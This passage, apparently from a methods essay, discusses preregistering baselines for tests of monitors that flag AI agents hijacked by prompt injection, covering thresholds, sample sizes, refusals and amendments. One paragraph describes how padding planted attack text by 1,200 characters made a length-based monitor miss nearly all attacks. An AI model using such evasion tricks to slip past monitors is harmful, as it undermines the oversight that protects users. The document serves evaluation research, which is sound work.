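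In Gao's four settings, adding a probe produced gains in the two comparisons made after earlier results were known, but not in the two prospective ones. Earlier choices that favored the probe could explain this difference. So could the task, since the retrospective comparisons concerned single requests, which may be easier than predicting what an agent will do next. Four settings are too few to separate the two explanations.

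### Strong baselines, locked early or added late

Researchers in other parts of machine learning have also registered baselines in advance. In *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category*, Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026) tested how well three large models of gene activity predict the strength of a cell's reaction when a gene is suppressed. Before the test, they fixed a strong baseline that uses the gene measurements directly and a weak control that replaces the model's output with random numbers.

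The best model, Geneformer, explained 83.6% of the variation on one dataset and 79.4% on the other. It beat random numbers by 18 and 25 percentage points, and the strong baseline by 0.5 and 2.9 points. To count as a strong success, a model had to beat the strong baseline by at least 2 points on average and by more than 2 points in at least four of five training runs. Geneformer met the first condition on one dataset and did not meet the second condition on either. The other two models scored below the strong baseline.

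All three models still received the registered label "partial external replication", even though two had lost to the baseline, because a positive average gain over the random numbers was enough for it. Fixing a label before the test prevents researchers from changing its meaning, but they can still choose a generous name that hides such losses from anyone who reads only the label.

Cao and Song (2026), in *The norm, not the labels*, added their strongest baseline after the registered runs. They trained neural networks to predict the stresses in solid parts with cavities. Engineers normally calculate these stresses by solving large systems of equations. Four registered runs tested whether the way of measuring error during training matters, and the code blocked any run whose settings differed from the registered ones. The baseline added later, the Ritz projection, is a classical method that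 approximates the solution with 495 unknowns and needs no training.

| Method | Average stress error | Error in peak stress |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the most similar known part | 71.7% | 123% |
| Network trained without solved examples | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| Ritz projection | 4.5% | 22.3% |
| Network trained on solved examples, measuring error by energy | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The network trained without solved examples looks 13 times as accurate as copying a similar part. It is slightly worse than the Ritz projection on average stress and better only on peak stress. The comparison with the Ritz projection isn't quite even, because the projection needs a matrix describing each new part and the network doesn't.

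Cao and Song specified this baseline after exploratory tests on other data, so they did not choose it blind. But it reduced their method's apparent advantage, which makes it much easier to trust than a late addition that favoured the method.

Another of their changes made the outcome more favourable. One registered comparison had an overall go or no-go verdict that depended on three conditions. After the initial run, they amended one condition to ignore the networks trained on the fewest examples. Under the original wording, the verdict would have been "no-go". They report this and rightly base their claims on the measured errors instead, because a verdict that changes after such an amendment is not informative.

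### A baseline that nobody could look up

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way to stop researchers whose methods rely on a language model from looking up scores before they register. The researcher registers the prompts, the analysis and a rule for choosing the model, then runs the test on the first eligible model released afterwards.

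One paper examined how researchers who use language models to label data can reword the prompt until they get the result they want. It used two questions with known answers. The first was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (none), and the second was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days (about half the time). A prompt or setting counted as a successful "hack" if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or at least 53% of the second days as lower in calories.

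One study registered eleven configurations with AsPredicted on 25 March 2026. Six days later, xAI released Grok 4.20, which met the study's rule. Seven configurations had hacked the previous model, GPT 5.4, and only one of those seven also hacked Grok.

GPT 5.4 came out shortly before the registration and wasn't on its list of pilot models. Thomas and colleagues say that this doesn't affect the confirmatory test, although all seven hacks come from GPT 5.4. In practice, the omission makes little difference, because five configurations had hacked the previous model, GPT 5.3 Chat, and none of them worked on Grok.

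Over all twenty models, 32 of 44 hacks on the calorie question failed on the next model, so the protocol succeeded 73% of the time. Part of this is probably due to lucky results not repeating, since 53 out of 100 is well within the range of chance. In the published results, 44 of 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) crossed the threshold, compared with 27% for the next model after a hack. A hack on one model was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the same configuration would hack the next. This supports the protocol whether the original hacks came from luck or from quirks of one model.

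The same rule could apply to a prompted monitor used as a baseline. Nobody could choose the baseline for its low score, because the score wouldn't exist yet. The wait would also be short. In the period that Thomas and colleagues studied, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited two weeks on average for the next eligible model. But the rule wouldn't stop a researcher from registering a careless prompt, and a new model might only partly compensate for it.

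### Results that arrived too early

Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, trained sixty small systems that each made four calls in a row to the same language model. Each call handled one step of an arithmetic problem and passed a message to the next. In the baseline systems, each call had access to all the instructions, while in some others it had access only to its own. Marincat deposited the protocol with Software Heritage, an outside archive for code, before generating the random seeds.

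The plan was to start evaluation only after all sixty systems had finished training. The software instead evaluated each system as soon as its training finished, so Marincat saw results before the planned embargo ended. After those results were visible, Marincat also corrected the number of questions in one diagnostic from 1,224 to 2,448.

Neither event is likely to explain the result. The corrected number follows from the design, which has 12 operations, 3 positions, 17 starting values and 4 wordings, and Marincat reports no other change to the protocol after seeing results. The effect was also far larger than the plan required. On new combinations of two operations, median accuracy was 100% with restricted reading and 15% in the matching baseline. The plan required a difference of 20 percentage points in at least 11 of 12 pairs, and the smallest difference was 71 points with two operations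 and 39 with three. A gain of 2 points would be much harder to believe after the same breach, especially as Marincat didn't keep some of the records needed to check how the study ran.

The baseline caused a more serious problem. Restricting what a call can read also reveals which instruction is its own. To make the comparison fair, Marincat labelled the instructions "mine" and "other" in some of the baseline systems, and registered a check on whether those systems used the labels. None of the twelve did. The plan had already specified that, in this case, Marincat could report the large difference but could not claim that it remains when both kinds of system can identify their own instruction. Abbasi and colleagues had no such rule for M5, so they had to decide what to do once the baseline had already failed.

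### Who kept the record and what changed

| Study | Fixed in advance | Who held the record | What changed | What the change cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi and colleagues | Eight predictions about a released monitor | The researchers, as a hash | Five amendments, including a new baseline | M5 remains untested |
| Gao, AgentDojo | Probes, text baseline, threshold rule, unit, minimum of 40 unsafe cases | The researcher, as hashes | How to treat a score equal to the threshold | Nothing, since every decision stayed the same |
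| Gao, browser agent | The same kind of plan | The researcher, as hashes | The same correction | Nothing, since too few safe cases had already ruled out a threshold |
| Shoeibi and Yousefi | Strong baseline, controls, pass marks | The researchers, in a locked file | Two more models tested under the same rules | Those two have no registration of their own |
| Cao and Song | Settings, metrics and criteria for four runs | A public code repository | A stronger baseline and one amended condition | Part of the method's advantage, and the value of the go or no-go verdict |
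| Thomas and colleagues | Prompts, thresholds, rule for choosing the model | AsPredicted | Comparison with a model missing from the pilot list | Very little |
| Marincat | Comparisons, pass marks, code | Software Heritage | One corrected number, and results seen early | Protection against being swayed by early results |

Marincat's study had an outside record but still didn't stay on schedule. Abbasi and colleagues reported that M5 had gone wrong even without such a record. The researchers in all these studies disclosed changes they could have kept quiet about. But they had all volunteered to register, and the same forms might work less well if conferences made them compulsory.

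The problems with the two monitor tests were also easier to find than the results. Running the word-count classifier on AgentDojo would have shown that it flagged nothing, and counting the safe calibration cases would have shown that there were only 23. Neither check requires scores from the new monitor, so a researcher can do both without learning whether it beats the baseline.

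## How to write a plan that fixes the baselines

A plan for a monitor test is mostly a list of choices that researchers have to make anyway, and it takes only a few pages. The hard part is being exact, because a vague entry leaves researchers free to interpret it after they have seen the scores.

Suppose a team has built an activation probe that detects hijacked agents. The team wants to compare it with a length rule, a TF-IDF classifier and a prompted monitor. Each method gets at most 40 settings and a false-alarm budget of 5%.

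### The claim and the deciding baseline

The team starts with the claim because it determines which baseline matters most. Here, the claim is that the probe catches more hijacked runs on new tasks than a prompted monitor does when both are limited to a 5% false-alarm rate. The prompted monitor is therefore the most important baseline. The team uses the length rule and the TF-IDF classifier to check whether unsafe runs can be identified by their length or wording.

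The team then describes each baseline in enough detail that a stranger could run it. For the prompted monitor, that means the model version, the full prompt, the parts of the trace it receives, the reasoning effort and the rule that turns its answers into an alarm. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists the model, prompt wording and settings among the choices that researchers can exploit. They can easily try another combination, and few reporting rules would reveal that they had.

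Some settings turn out to be unavailable. Abbasi and colleagues couldn't fix the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, for Claude Sonnet 5.5, because the provider's batch service rejected that setting. They also repeated about 500 calls to each of their two models and got the same verdict 97% of the time. Because a prompted monitor can change its verdict even when nothing else has changed, the team writing the plan should also register how many times it calls the model for each run.

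Simple baselines need the same care. Abbasi and colleagues' TF-IDF classifier, for example, counts single words and word pairs that occur in at least two training texts, and keeps at most 50,000 of them. Anyone could rebuild it with the training data and one more line describing the logistic regression.

### Forty settings for each method

Next, the team lists what it may vary for each method:

| Method | Settings |
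|---|---|
| Activation probe | Layer, way of combining steps, penalty on large weights |
| Prompted monitor | Ten prompts on each of four language models |
| TF-IDF classifier | Words or word pairs, size of the vocabulary, penalty on large weights |
| Length rule | What to count (steps, tool calls or characters), and whether long or short runs are suspicious |

The length rule has fewer than 40 sensible settings, so the team tries them all. That includes checking whether to flag shorter or longer tool outputs, since Abbasi and colleagues found that hijacked runs had shorter outputs than safe ones on AgentDrift but slightly longer ones on AgentDojo.

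The team picks the best setting for every method by the same measure on the same validation runs. That measure should be recall at a 5% false-positive rate, since the test will compare the methods on it. Equal tuning is practical here because, with 300 validation runs and one call per run, the 40 versions of the prompted monitor take 12,000 calls. At the four seconds per call that Advani measured for similar judges, that is about 13 hours even if the calls run one after another.

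Giving each method forty settings doesn't make up for the months the team spent developing the probe. The team should state roughly how many versions of the probe it tried before it registered the plan. It should also ask someone experienced with prompted monitors to write the ten prompts, because a person who has only worked on probes may write poor ones.

The plan should also fix the number of training runs for any method whose training depends on random seeds. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of software that finds conflicts between Chinese laws, registered 18 runs with OSF and ruled out adding more. It tied the seeds to the hash of the registered file, so the researchers couldn't pick seeds that gave good results.

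### Data, filters and thresholds

The team needs four sets of runs, and no task may appear in more than one of them:

| Set | Purpose | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fit the probe and the TF-IDF classifier | The same runs for both |
| Validation | Choose among the settings | 100 unsafe, 200 safe |
| Calibration | Set the thresholds | 400 safe |
| Test | Make the deciding comparison | 155 unsafe, 400 safe |

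The prompted monitor should have access to the training runs too, as a source of worked examples for its prompts.

The plan should also specify any filter on the data. Abbasi and colleagues dropped AgentDojo runs with fewer than two tool calls, which removed 38% of the runs without an attack and only 3% of the hijacked ones. Run length alone partly separates the two groups, so such a filter changes how well a length rule scores.

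The mix of safe runs matters just as much. Besides ordinary safe runs, AgentDrift contains "hard negatives", which detectors are more likely to mistake for attacks. At one threshold, Abbasi and colleagues' classifier on summary features and tool counts flagged 11.8% of the ordinary safe runs and 38.7% of the hard negatives. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if all the other runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A team that chose the mix after seeing the results could triple its reported precision without changing the detector.

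The team sets the thresholds for all four methods using the same 400 safe calibration runs. To be 95% confident that a method's true false-positive rate is at most 5%, the team sets its threshold at the thirteenth-highest score and flags only runs that score above it. On average, this flags about 3.2% of safe runs. Many runs have the same number of steps, so the length rule needs a registered way to break ties, such as the number of characters.

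Evidence from another field suggests that the threshold deserves this attention. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) kept systems' predictions fixed and changed only the scoring. Most of their tests were on software that extracts relations between people, places and other things from documents. Two systems swapped ranks in 13 cases, and ten of those swaps came from switching between a fixed threshold and one chosen by the system's own decoding rule.

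### How many unsafe runs the test needs

The team has to name one deciding metric, which here is the difference in recall at the locked thresholds. In the template that Hofman and colleagues proposed, the sample answer on metrics lists alternatives joined by "OR", so a researcher who copied it unchanged would leave the choice open.

Every method scores the same test runs, so the team can use a paired test. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is usually McNemar's test, which ignores the runs on which two monitors agree. It tests whether one monitor is right in more of the disagreements than chance would explain. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) used it as the deciding test in a comparison of ways to improve software tests and required both p < 0.05 and a difference in the predicted direction.

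Let q be the share of unsafe runs that exactly one of the two monitors catches, and d the gain in recall. If q is 20% and d is 10 points, the probe alone catches 15% of the unsafe runs and the prompted monitor alone catches 5%. The number of unsafe runs needed is

n = [1.96 × √q + 0.84 × √(q − d²)]² ÷ d².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5% and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting the gain if it is real. With q = 0.20 and d = 0.10,

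n = [1.96 × 0.447 + 0.84 × 0.436]² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 1.55 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 155.

The team can expect the probe and the prompted monitor to disagree on about 31 of 155 unsafe runs. The probe would be right on about 23 of these and the prompted monitor on about 8. With a continuity correction, which makes the test more conservative when counts are small, the team needs about 174 runs.

The number depends heavily on the two assumptions:

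| Unsafe runs on which the monitors disagree | Gain to detect | Unsafe runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | 155 |
| 30% | 10 points | 234 |
| 40% | 10 points | 312 |
| 20% | 5 points | 626 |

The team can estimate the disagreement rate from its validation runs. With 100 unsafe runs, an estimate of 20% could be off by about 8 points either way, so a cautious team would plan for 30% and collect 234 unsafe runs for the test.

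Pairing greatly reduces the number of runs a team needs. Without it, the team would need 356 unsafe runs per monitor to detect a difference between recalls of 60% and 70%. The calculation assumes independent runs, so ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten independent runs. Gao's test on AgentDojo had 38 unsafe cases. If two monitors disagreed on 20% of them, the test would have 80% power only for a gain of about 20 points, which would require one monitor to be right in nearly every disagreement.

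A team that claims to beat all three baselines needs more unsafe runs, because it has to succeed in every comparison. It needs 235 to guarantee at least an 80% chance of doing so, assuming the gain and disagreement are the same in each comparison. If 2% of an agent's real runs were unsafe, collecting even 155 unsafe runs would take about 7,750 runs in total, so most teams will have to produce unsafe runs on purpose.

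### The smallest gain that counts

A real gain can still be too small to matter. The probe needs access to the agent's activations and has to be retrained whenever the agent's model changes. The team might decide that less than 10 points of extra recall wouldn't justify this work.

With 155 unsafe runs and 20% disagreement, the 95% interval extends about 7 points on either side of the measured gain. A measured gain of 8 points would show that the probe is better, but not that it is at least 10 points better. To show a 10-point advantage, the team would have to measure a gain of about 17 points or collect far more runs.

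When Cao and Song compared two networks, they counted a difference only if it exceeded both 10% and twice its standard error. If the team in the example similarly required a measured gain of at least 10 points, a probe whose true gain is exactly 10 points would pass only about half the time. The team can still choose such a rule, but it should know the odds before registering it.

### Refusals and failed runs

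A language model sometimes refuses to judge a trace or gives an answer that the software can't read. In their test on AgentDojo, Abbasi and colleagues counted Claude Sonnet 5.5's 174 refusals as flags, which is how the monitor's released software treats unreadable answers. This gave a false-positive rate of 3.8%, compared with 2.8% when they left the refusals out.

Thomas and colleagues registered a different rule for their test of language models that label data. They retried each invalid answer once with the same settings and dropped it if the retry also failed. If more than half of a model's answers were invalid, they discarded the model. They needed this rule because Gemini 3 Pro Preview exceeded that limit with every configuration on both of their questions.

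The team should register the same treatment of a monitor's refusals that it would use in deployment. If a person would look at a trace that the monitor refused to judge, a refusal counts as an alarm, and the team gives refused runs the highest possible score in both calibration and testing. If the prompted monitor refuses 13 or more of the 400 safe calibration runs, the threshold will sit at the highest possible score and no run can exceed it. The limit for replacing the model should therefore be 13 refusals, which is much stricter than a limit of one half.

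If the team drops a run for one monitor, it must drop that run for the other too, since the test is paired. The team can also report results that exclude the refused runs, next to the main result.

The plan also needs a rule for repeating crashed runs, because a team that repeats only disappointing runs can improve its score. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, the researchers never repeated a run that had produced a valid result. After one run failed four times, they wrote down that they would record it as missing if the fifth attempt failed, and they did so when it failed. It would have been better to set the limit before the first attempt.

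### What the team reports for each result

Before the test, the team writes the sentence that it will publish for each possible result. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) did this with claim templates, including templates for failure, and hashed them together with its criteria. All three of its early tests failed. Cao and Song likewise declared in advance that either outcome of each registered run would be publishable.

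For the example, with about 20% disagreement on 155 unsafe runs, the table could look like this:

| Gain over the prompted monitor | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| Above 7 points, with a significant lead over both simple baselines | The probe catches more hijacked runs than a tuned prompted monitor on this test |
| Above 7 points, without a significant lead over both simple baselines | The same gain, with the simple baseline's recall in the same sentence and no claim that the probe detects more than length or wording |
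| Between 3 and 7 points | The test is inconclusive, since both no gain and a gain of 10 points remain possible |
| Between −7 and 3 points | The test found no reliable difference and rules out a gain of 10 points |
| Below −7 points | The prompted monitor is better, stated in the abstract |

The size of gain needed for a win depends on how often the two monitors disagree in the test, so the team registers the rule in terms of the 95% interval for the probe's gain over the prompted monitor. The probe wins if the whole interval is above zero, and the prompted monitor wins if the whole interval is below zero. If the probe gives more false alarms than the prompted monitor, the team raises the probe's threshold until both have the same number. The team then claims a win for the probe only if the gain is still significant at that threshold.

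Lu used a stricter rule for when a baseline wins. One of the physics-inspired methods had to beat a standard baseline by at least three standard deviations to pass, and Lu would shelve it if it didn't beat that baseline at all. A team could do the same with the length rule as the baseline, since a test gives little support to a complicated monitor that can't outscore a step count.

A length rule can win the comparison and still be a poor monitor. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the text that attackers had planted in AgentDrift's tool outputs. The classifier on summary features and tool counts relied heavily on the length of those outputs, and its recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. The researchers didn't check whether the longer attacks would still succeed against an agent. The team could register the same change to the test runs as a secondary test, to tell a useful baseline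 from one that an attacker could easily evade.

Attackers may also hijack the agent too rarely to produce the planned 155 unsafe runs. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a study of the software around a language model, registered "premise not met" as a valid result in case its tests produced nothing to compare. Including such a result in the plan makes researchers less tempted to relax a definition until they have enough cases.

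### Recording the plan and changing it

The team deposits the plan with an outside registry. *What Does a Harness Repair?* published a hash of its plan but recorded the plan's date only in the researchers' private repository, so readers cannot check the date.

A registry can also make it harder to register several plans and reveal only the successful one. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo, though someone could still spread the plans over several registries.

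Software can enforce part of the plan. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, the command that starts an experiment won't run if the plan differs from the registered copy by a single byte. The team should also have its software withhold all test scores until every method has finished, because the plan alone didn't stop Marincat from seeing early results.

Even a careful plan will probably need changes. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Patching the Protocol*, describe three repairs to their own registered studies, in which language models proposed rules for scheduling, payment and the assignment of tasks. They sort repairs by the type of fault and by whether data already existed:

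| Fault | Their example | A comparable fault in a monitor test |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes | It had no procedure for one kind of unsolvable problem | The software can't read an empty tool output |
| The design is impossible | A budget of 50 had to cover payments of at least 60 | No run can exceed the baseline's threshold |
| The measurement is silently wrong | Scoring one method altered the data for the next, so all got the same score | The software scores every run with the same cached answer |

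The program crashed after producing 37 pairs of problems. Chen and colleagues then extended a registered rule for replacing unsolvable problems and checked that none of the 37 pairs would have needed the extended rule. They published the check so that readers can repeat it. They prohibit any change to the criteria, thresholds or scoring after data collection, because no check can fix data that the program measured wrongly.

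Their scheme comes from only three cases, which they judged themselves. They also admit choosing the new values, such as a budget of 100 instead of 50, by judgment. A team could use the same freedom to make a repaired baseline weak, so a rule for choosing the replacement values is safer.

Each amendment should give the date, the reason, the exact change and the scores the team had already seen. Lu, Zhu and Li logged 147 amendments and added a summary sheet with a line for each. This is admirably open, but few readers will assess that many changes. A team should therefore list amendments that affect a baseline, a threshold or the deciding metric first.

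### Baselines that go out of date

A common objection is that a registered baseline will be obsolete by the time the paper appears, because companies replace their language models within months. If the plan names one model, the team might have to compare its monitor with last year's baseline.

The team can register a rule for choosing the model instead of naming one. For example, it could commit to taking the newest general-purpose model from each of three named companies and the newest open-weight model from a named list on 1 March. It would then try ten prompts on each model and keep the model and prompt with the highest validation recall. "The best available model" would be too vague, because the team could decide afterwards what "best" means.

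Thomas and colleagues recommend criteria precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies. They suggest naming the model families, setting limits on price and invalid answers, requiring a minimum benchmark score and saying what happens if a new family appears.

Simply waiting for a newer model protects much less against false effects than registering a plan first. At least one of Thomas and colleagues' configurations still produced a false effect on four of the six models released after their registration. A researcher free to search the configurations could have found and reported it.

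Their protocol keeps the prompt fixed when the model changes. But a baseline's old prompt may work badly on a new model, so the team should register the procedure for tuning the prompt and repeat it for each new model.

The old baseline stays in the results beside the new one. *Gubernaut* (2026), a study of a system that regulates emotion in AI agents, froze its results for three model families before registering an extension to a fourth. The extension could add rows and columns but not change the earlier ones. If the probe beats the March model and loses to one released in September, readers should see both results, because together they show how long the advantage lasted.

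If a team adds a newer model as a baseline after publishing its test runs, that model may have been trained on them, which would make the baseline look too strong. The team can keep some runs unpublished for later comparisons.

### Baselines that break

A baseline can also fail for reasons unrelated to its quality, as the word-count classifier did in Abbasi and colleagues' registered test. A pilot on separate tasks would catch most such failures. In the pilot, the team runs every baseline at its calibrated threshold and checks that it flags something, rarely refuses and gives different scores to different runs.

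Thirty unsafe pilot runs are enough to detect a baseline that never raises an alarm, because even a baseline that catches only 10% of unsafe runs would flag at least one of the 30 about 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues needed only one trial to discover that their budget was impossible. If they had missed this, they would have rejected every proposed rule and might have concluded that language models can't design payment schemes.

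The plan also names a substitute for each baseline and the fault that triggers a switch to it. For the prompted monitor, the substitute could be the combination that does best on validation data among those that use a different language model. The trigger must depend only on the baseline's behaviour, such as 13 refusals or no alarms, and not on whether the probe beats it.

A pilot gives the team some idea of how strong each baseline is. Chen and colleagues discard pilot results, which keeps them out of the final data, but the researchers still remember them. *Located but Not Releasable* reports any pilot results that influenced the design, which is better because readers can see what the researchers knew when they chose a baseline.

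### Room for exploration

Researchers often find something interesting by trying things they hadn't planned. One of the six students in Hofman and colleagues' trial worried that registration would have ruled out an earlier study of how a type of neural network behaves. The student then realised that the study had been exploratory and hadn't needed a plan.

The same division works for monitors. The team can try anything on the training and validation data before it freezes the methods. After the test, it can examine individual runs, other thresholds and other metrics, as long as it labels those results exploratory. Only the deciding comparison and the checks that support it have to stay fixed.

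An unexpected result can become the claim that the next plan tests. *What Does a Harness Repair?* registered its third study after seeing a pattern in the first two, and it states that the direction of the pattern was already known. The main drawback of registering a plan is that the team can't use the 155 unsafe test runs to develop the probe. A team with only 60 unsafe runs in total might sensibly publish an exploratory study without claiming to beat any baseline.

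### Other safeguards

Registration doesn't make a weak baseline strong, so it works best together with measures that do:

| Safeguard | What it adds | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline's inventors tune it | Experience that a search over settings can't replace | Their time | They may decline, and a prompted monitor may have no clear inventor |
| Adversarial collaboration | Supporters of each method agree on the test beforehand | Long negotiations | Both sides may overlook a simple rule |
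| Third-party evaluation | People with no stake in the result tune and run every method | Money, and access to the monitor | The evaluators may know one kind of method better |
| Shared task with a hidden test set | Entrants can't choose settings by their test scores | An organiser and a steady supply of new runs | Repeated entries gradually reveal the test set |
| Full tuning record | Readers can see every trial and compare the methods at smaller budgets | Some storage and tidying | It can't show settings that nobody tried |

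Inventors are most useful where details outside the listed settings matter, as they did for the film-rating baseline that went uncorrected for five years. Because inventors also have an interest in the result, they should get the same validation runs and limit of 40 settings as the team.

Adversarial collaboration suits disputes in which both sides have evidence, such as whether probes beat prompted monitors. The two sides would each predict the result and agree on what would change their minds. If Wen's and Semenov's groups had planned their optimizer tests together, they could have varied the batch size on purpose instead of reporting two different winners.

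In a shared task, as Hofman and colleagues describe it, the organiser usually publishes training and validation data but keeps the test answers secret. Every entrant tunes their own method, which removes much of the inequality in effort. The organiser should also enter a length rule and a word-count classifier, because neither can win and few entrants will submit them. Hofman and colleagues expect registration to matter less on standard benchmarks, where researchers have fewer choices to make, and most where fresh test data are hard to get. Fresh test data are usually hard to get for agent monitors.

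Lu, Zhu and Li propose another complement, which is to score the same predictions under several reasonable rules and declare a tie when the rules disagree about which system is better. On two sets of machine translations, this caught all 14 cases in which the choice of rule changed the winner, but 66% of the declared ties on one set and 88% on the other were false. For a monitor, this check is useful alongside the deciding comparison, but replacing that comparison with it would hide many real differences.

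The tuning record costs the least, and a team with no money for outside evaluators can still publish one. It should include the validation score, computing time and exact prompt or settings of every trial, including those that failed. The team has to start logging before it tunes anything, because it can't reliably reconstruct discarded trials later.
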